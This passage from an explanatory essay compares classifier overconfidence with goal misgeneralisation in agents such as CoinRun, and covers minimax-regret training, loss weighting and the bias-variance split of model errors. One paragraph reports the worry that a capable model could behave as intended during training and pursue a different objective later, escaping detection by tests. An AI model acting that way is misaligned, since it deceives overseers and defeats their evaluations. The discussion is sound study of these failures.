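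A classifier could learn to report its true probability of being right, or it could learn to report certainty every time. If it has memorised its training set, both rules give a probability of 1 on every training example, so the training loss cannot favour the first. The rules differ only when the classifier makes mistakes. Similarly, "reach the coin" and "move right" lead a game-playing agent to the same place when the coin is at the right-hand end of the level, but not when it is in the middle.

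In both cases, a good training score is poor evidence about behaviour outside training. The CoinRun agent earned nearly all the available reward, and the most overconfident image classifiers had training losses close to zero. More varied training helped both. Moving 2% of the coins greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and networks trained on fresh images were nearly calibrated.

However, rare counterexamples may not be enough, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove for training that comes close to the highest average reward without reaching it. Suppose that the total reward in each maze is between 0 and 1, and that the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops anywhere within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may produce this agent. In use, the cheese might be away from the corner in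 90% of mazes, and the agent might lose more than 0.5 each time it ignores the cheese. Its average reward would then be more than 0.45 below the best possible. The theorem shows that such an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

A penalty that is too weak describes this case better than it describes overconfidence. The proxy does lose some reward in the rare mazes, but less than the amount by which training falls short of the maximum. Better optimisation would therefore help, since a policy with the highest possible reward has to find the cheese in every training maze. By contrast, reducing the training loss further only makes a network that has memorised its labels more confident.

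The form of the objective also matters. An agent can lose only a limited amount of reward in a rare maze, however strongly it tends to head for the corner. Cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so even rare mistakes can keep a classifier's confidence down, provided that it cannot memorise them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the maze agent to minimise its worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between the highest reward possible in a maze and the reward the agent gets. An adversary repeatedly chooses the mazes where the agent's regret is largest, instead of drawing them at random. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. An agent within 0.02 of the lowest achievable worst-case regret will be within 0.02 of the best average reward on any mixture of these mazes. In experiments, existing methods of this kind resisted goal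 misgeneralisation better than ordinary training did, but they did not always prevent it.

The guarantee covers only mazes the adversary can construct, and it holds only if the reward is correct in all of them. Hein and colleagues' training on noise images had a similar limit, since it left confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs almost unchanged.

### Where the comparison fails

Calibration has a numerical target that can be checked. CoinRun also has a clear target, because its designers built the game around a coin. When a system writes reports or manages a project, people may disagree about what it should have done, and there may be no score to compare with its behaviour.

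Even a clear target helps only if the test can expose the fault. An overfitted classifier is too confident even on held-out images from the same source as its training images, so a standard test exposes the problem. The CoinRun agent passes the equivalent test because the coin is still at the right-hand end in new levels from the same source. Its fault appears only if someone thinks to move the coin. Overconfidence that arises only on data from a new source is equally hard to foresee, so the difference is as much between two of the causes in the table as between classifiers and agents.

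Other gaps between objective and behaviour are also usually harder to repair than overconfidence. Adjusting a single number, the temperature, can reduce a classifier's overconfidence. The CoinRun agent chooses the wrong actions, and no known single number would make it go to the coin instead of moving right. Its actor and critic had also learned different substitutes for the goal of reaching the coin.

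A classifier also computes the same probabilities for an image whether or not the image is part of a test. But Hubinger and colleagues worry that a sufficiently capable mesa-optimiser might behave as its designers wish during training, so that training does not change its objective, and pursue that objective later. They call this deceptive alignment. Calibration research offers no evidence about how likely it is, and the usual remedy of measuring more carefully on held-out data could fail to detect it.

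Despite these differences, some conclusions still hold. Training scores can distinguish wanted from unwanted behaviour only where the two would earn different scores. To rule out a behaviour, designers therefore need training situations in which it scores worse, and lowering the loss on existing situations is not enough. A systematic fault also does not by itself show that a system has a goal, because overconfidence arises without one.

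Overconfidence is much weaker evidence of how common misgeneralised goals are, or how hard they will be to remove. The success of temperature scaling is not a reason to expect that a misgeneralised goal in an agent can be fixed as easily.

### Building the aim into the loss

When a loss doesn't capture what the designers want, the obvious remedy is to change the loss so that it does. This worked fairly well for language models whose reward included a Brier score for stated confidence, but Autor and colleagues found that it can also backfire.

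Researchers trained two groups of classifiers on chest X-rays. They trained the first with a weighted cross-entropy in which pneumonia counted 99 times as much as any other class. They trained the second with ordinary cross-entropy, then multiplied each predicted probability by its class's weight and rescaled the results to sum to 1. With two classes, this adjustment turns a 1% probability of pneumonia into 50%, and 10% into 92%.

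The researchers judged both groups by the weighted loss on test images, the measure that the first group had trained on. The average loss was 0.805 for weighted training and 0.749 for ordinary training with the later adjustment. The worst of five runs with the later adjustment was better than the best run with weighted training. The later adjustment also had a lower average loss in all six other comparisons, by between 1% and 27%. The differences in the final classifications were smaller, and two comparisons showed no difference on average.

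Autor and colleagues explain this by separating two effects of the loss. It determines which answer is best given what the classifier has learned, and how much the classifier gains by learning more. Heavy weights are right for choosing the answer but can reduce the gain from learning more.

Suppose a classifier gives two equally common kinds of X-ray a 0.5 probability of pneumonia, when the true probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. Learning to tell them apart lowers ordinary cross-entropy by 0.082. If pneumonia cases are weighted 99 times as heavily as other cases, with the weights scaled to average 1, learning the same distinction lowers the loss by only 0.003, because the weighted classifier should report pneumonia with near certainty for both kinds.

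This explanation is less convincing for the pneumonia experiment. Only 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia, so most of the true probabilities were probably very low, and the paper acknowledges that weighting can increase the value of learning at extreme probabilities. Overfitting is another possible explanation, because the pneumonia images carry about 23% of the total weight, which makes the loss depend heavily on a few examples. The experiments do not show which explanation is right, but the practical result is the same either way.

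As with temperature scaling, the better method here was to learn probabilities with a proper loss and adjust them later, which is possible because the aim can be written as a rule for using probabilities. This method would not have helped the CoinRun agent, because its reward already expressed the aim.

### Systematic and erratic errors

Overconfidence is a systematic error, because the network repeatedly errs in the same direction. The CoinRun agent's error is systematic too. Other failures are erratic, as when a model gives a wrong answer once and a different answer when asked again. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the error in language models is systematic and how much is erratic.

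They asked a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its answers are right on average but scattered.

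The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more erratic on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Even on the same question, long attempts were considerably more erratic than short ones, although about equally accurate, so the difficulty of the questions does not fully explain the pattern.

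The effect of model size was less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more systematic on easy questions and equally or more erratic on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that descends step by step to the lowest point of a curved surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the networks improved more at aiming for the right point than at following a steady path to it.

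Averaging several answers reduces only the erratic part of a model's error, the variance. If a model has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance to 0.03 and leaves the bias unchanged. The erratic share of the error then falls from 75% to 23%. The researchers found the same pattern with o4-mini. An agent acting in the world often cannot use this method because it cannot undo earlier attempts.

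Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. The evidence is indirect. Their measure needs a known correct answer, so it provides little evidence about open-ended tasks or hidden objectives. Bias also has causes other than a wrong goal. A model may always give the same wrong answer to a chemistry question because it lacks the relevant knowledge.

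They further divide bias into the difference between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the difference between that objective and what the designers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks. Where the objective is badly chosen, they expect the second part to dominate as models improve, because greater capability reduces the other errors but not this one.

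Rewarding a language model only for correct answers can have this effect on a small scale. In the earlier example with three possible answers, the calibrated model is wrong 54% of the time, and exactly half of that error is variance under a squared-error measure. The model that earns the highest reward always gives the most likely answer and is wrong 40% of the time, but all of its error is bias. Asking the question again will not reveal any of this error, because the model gives the same answer each time.
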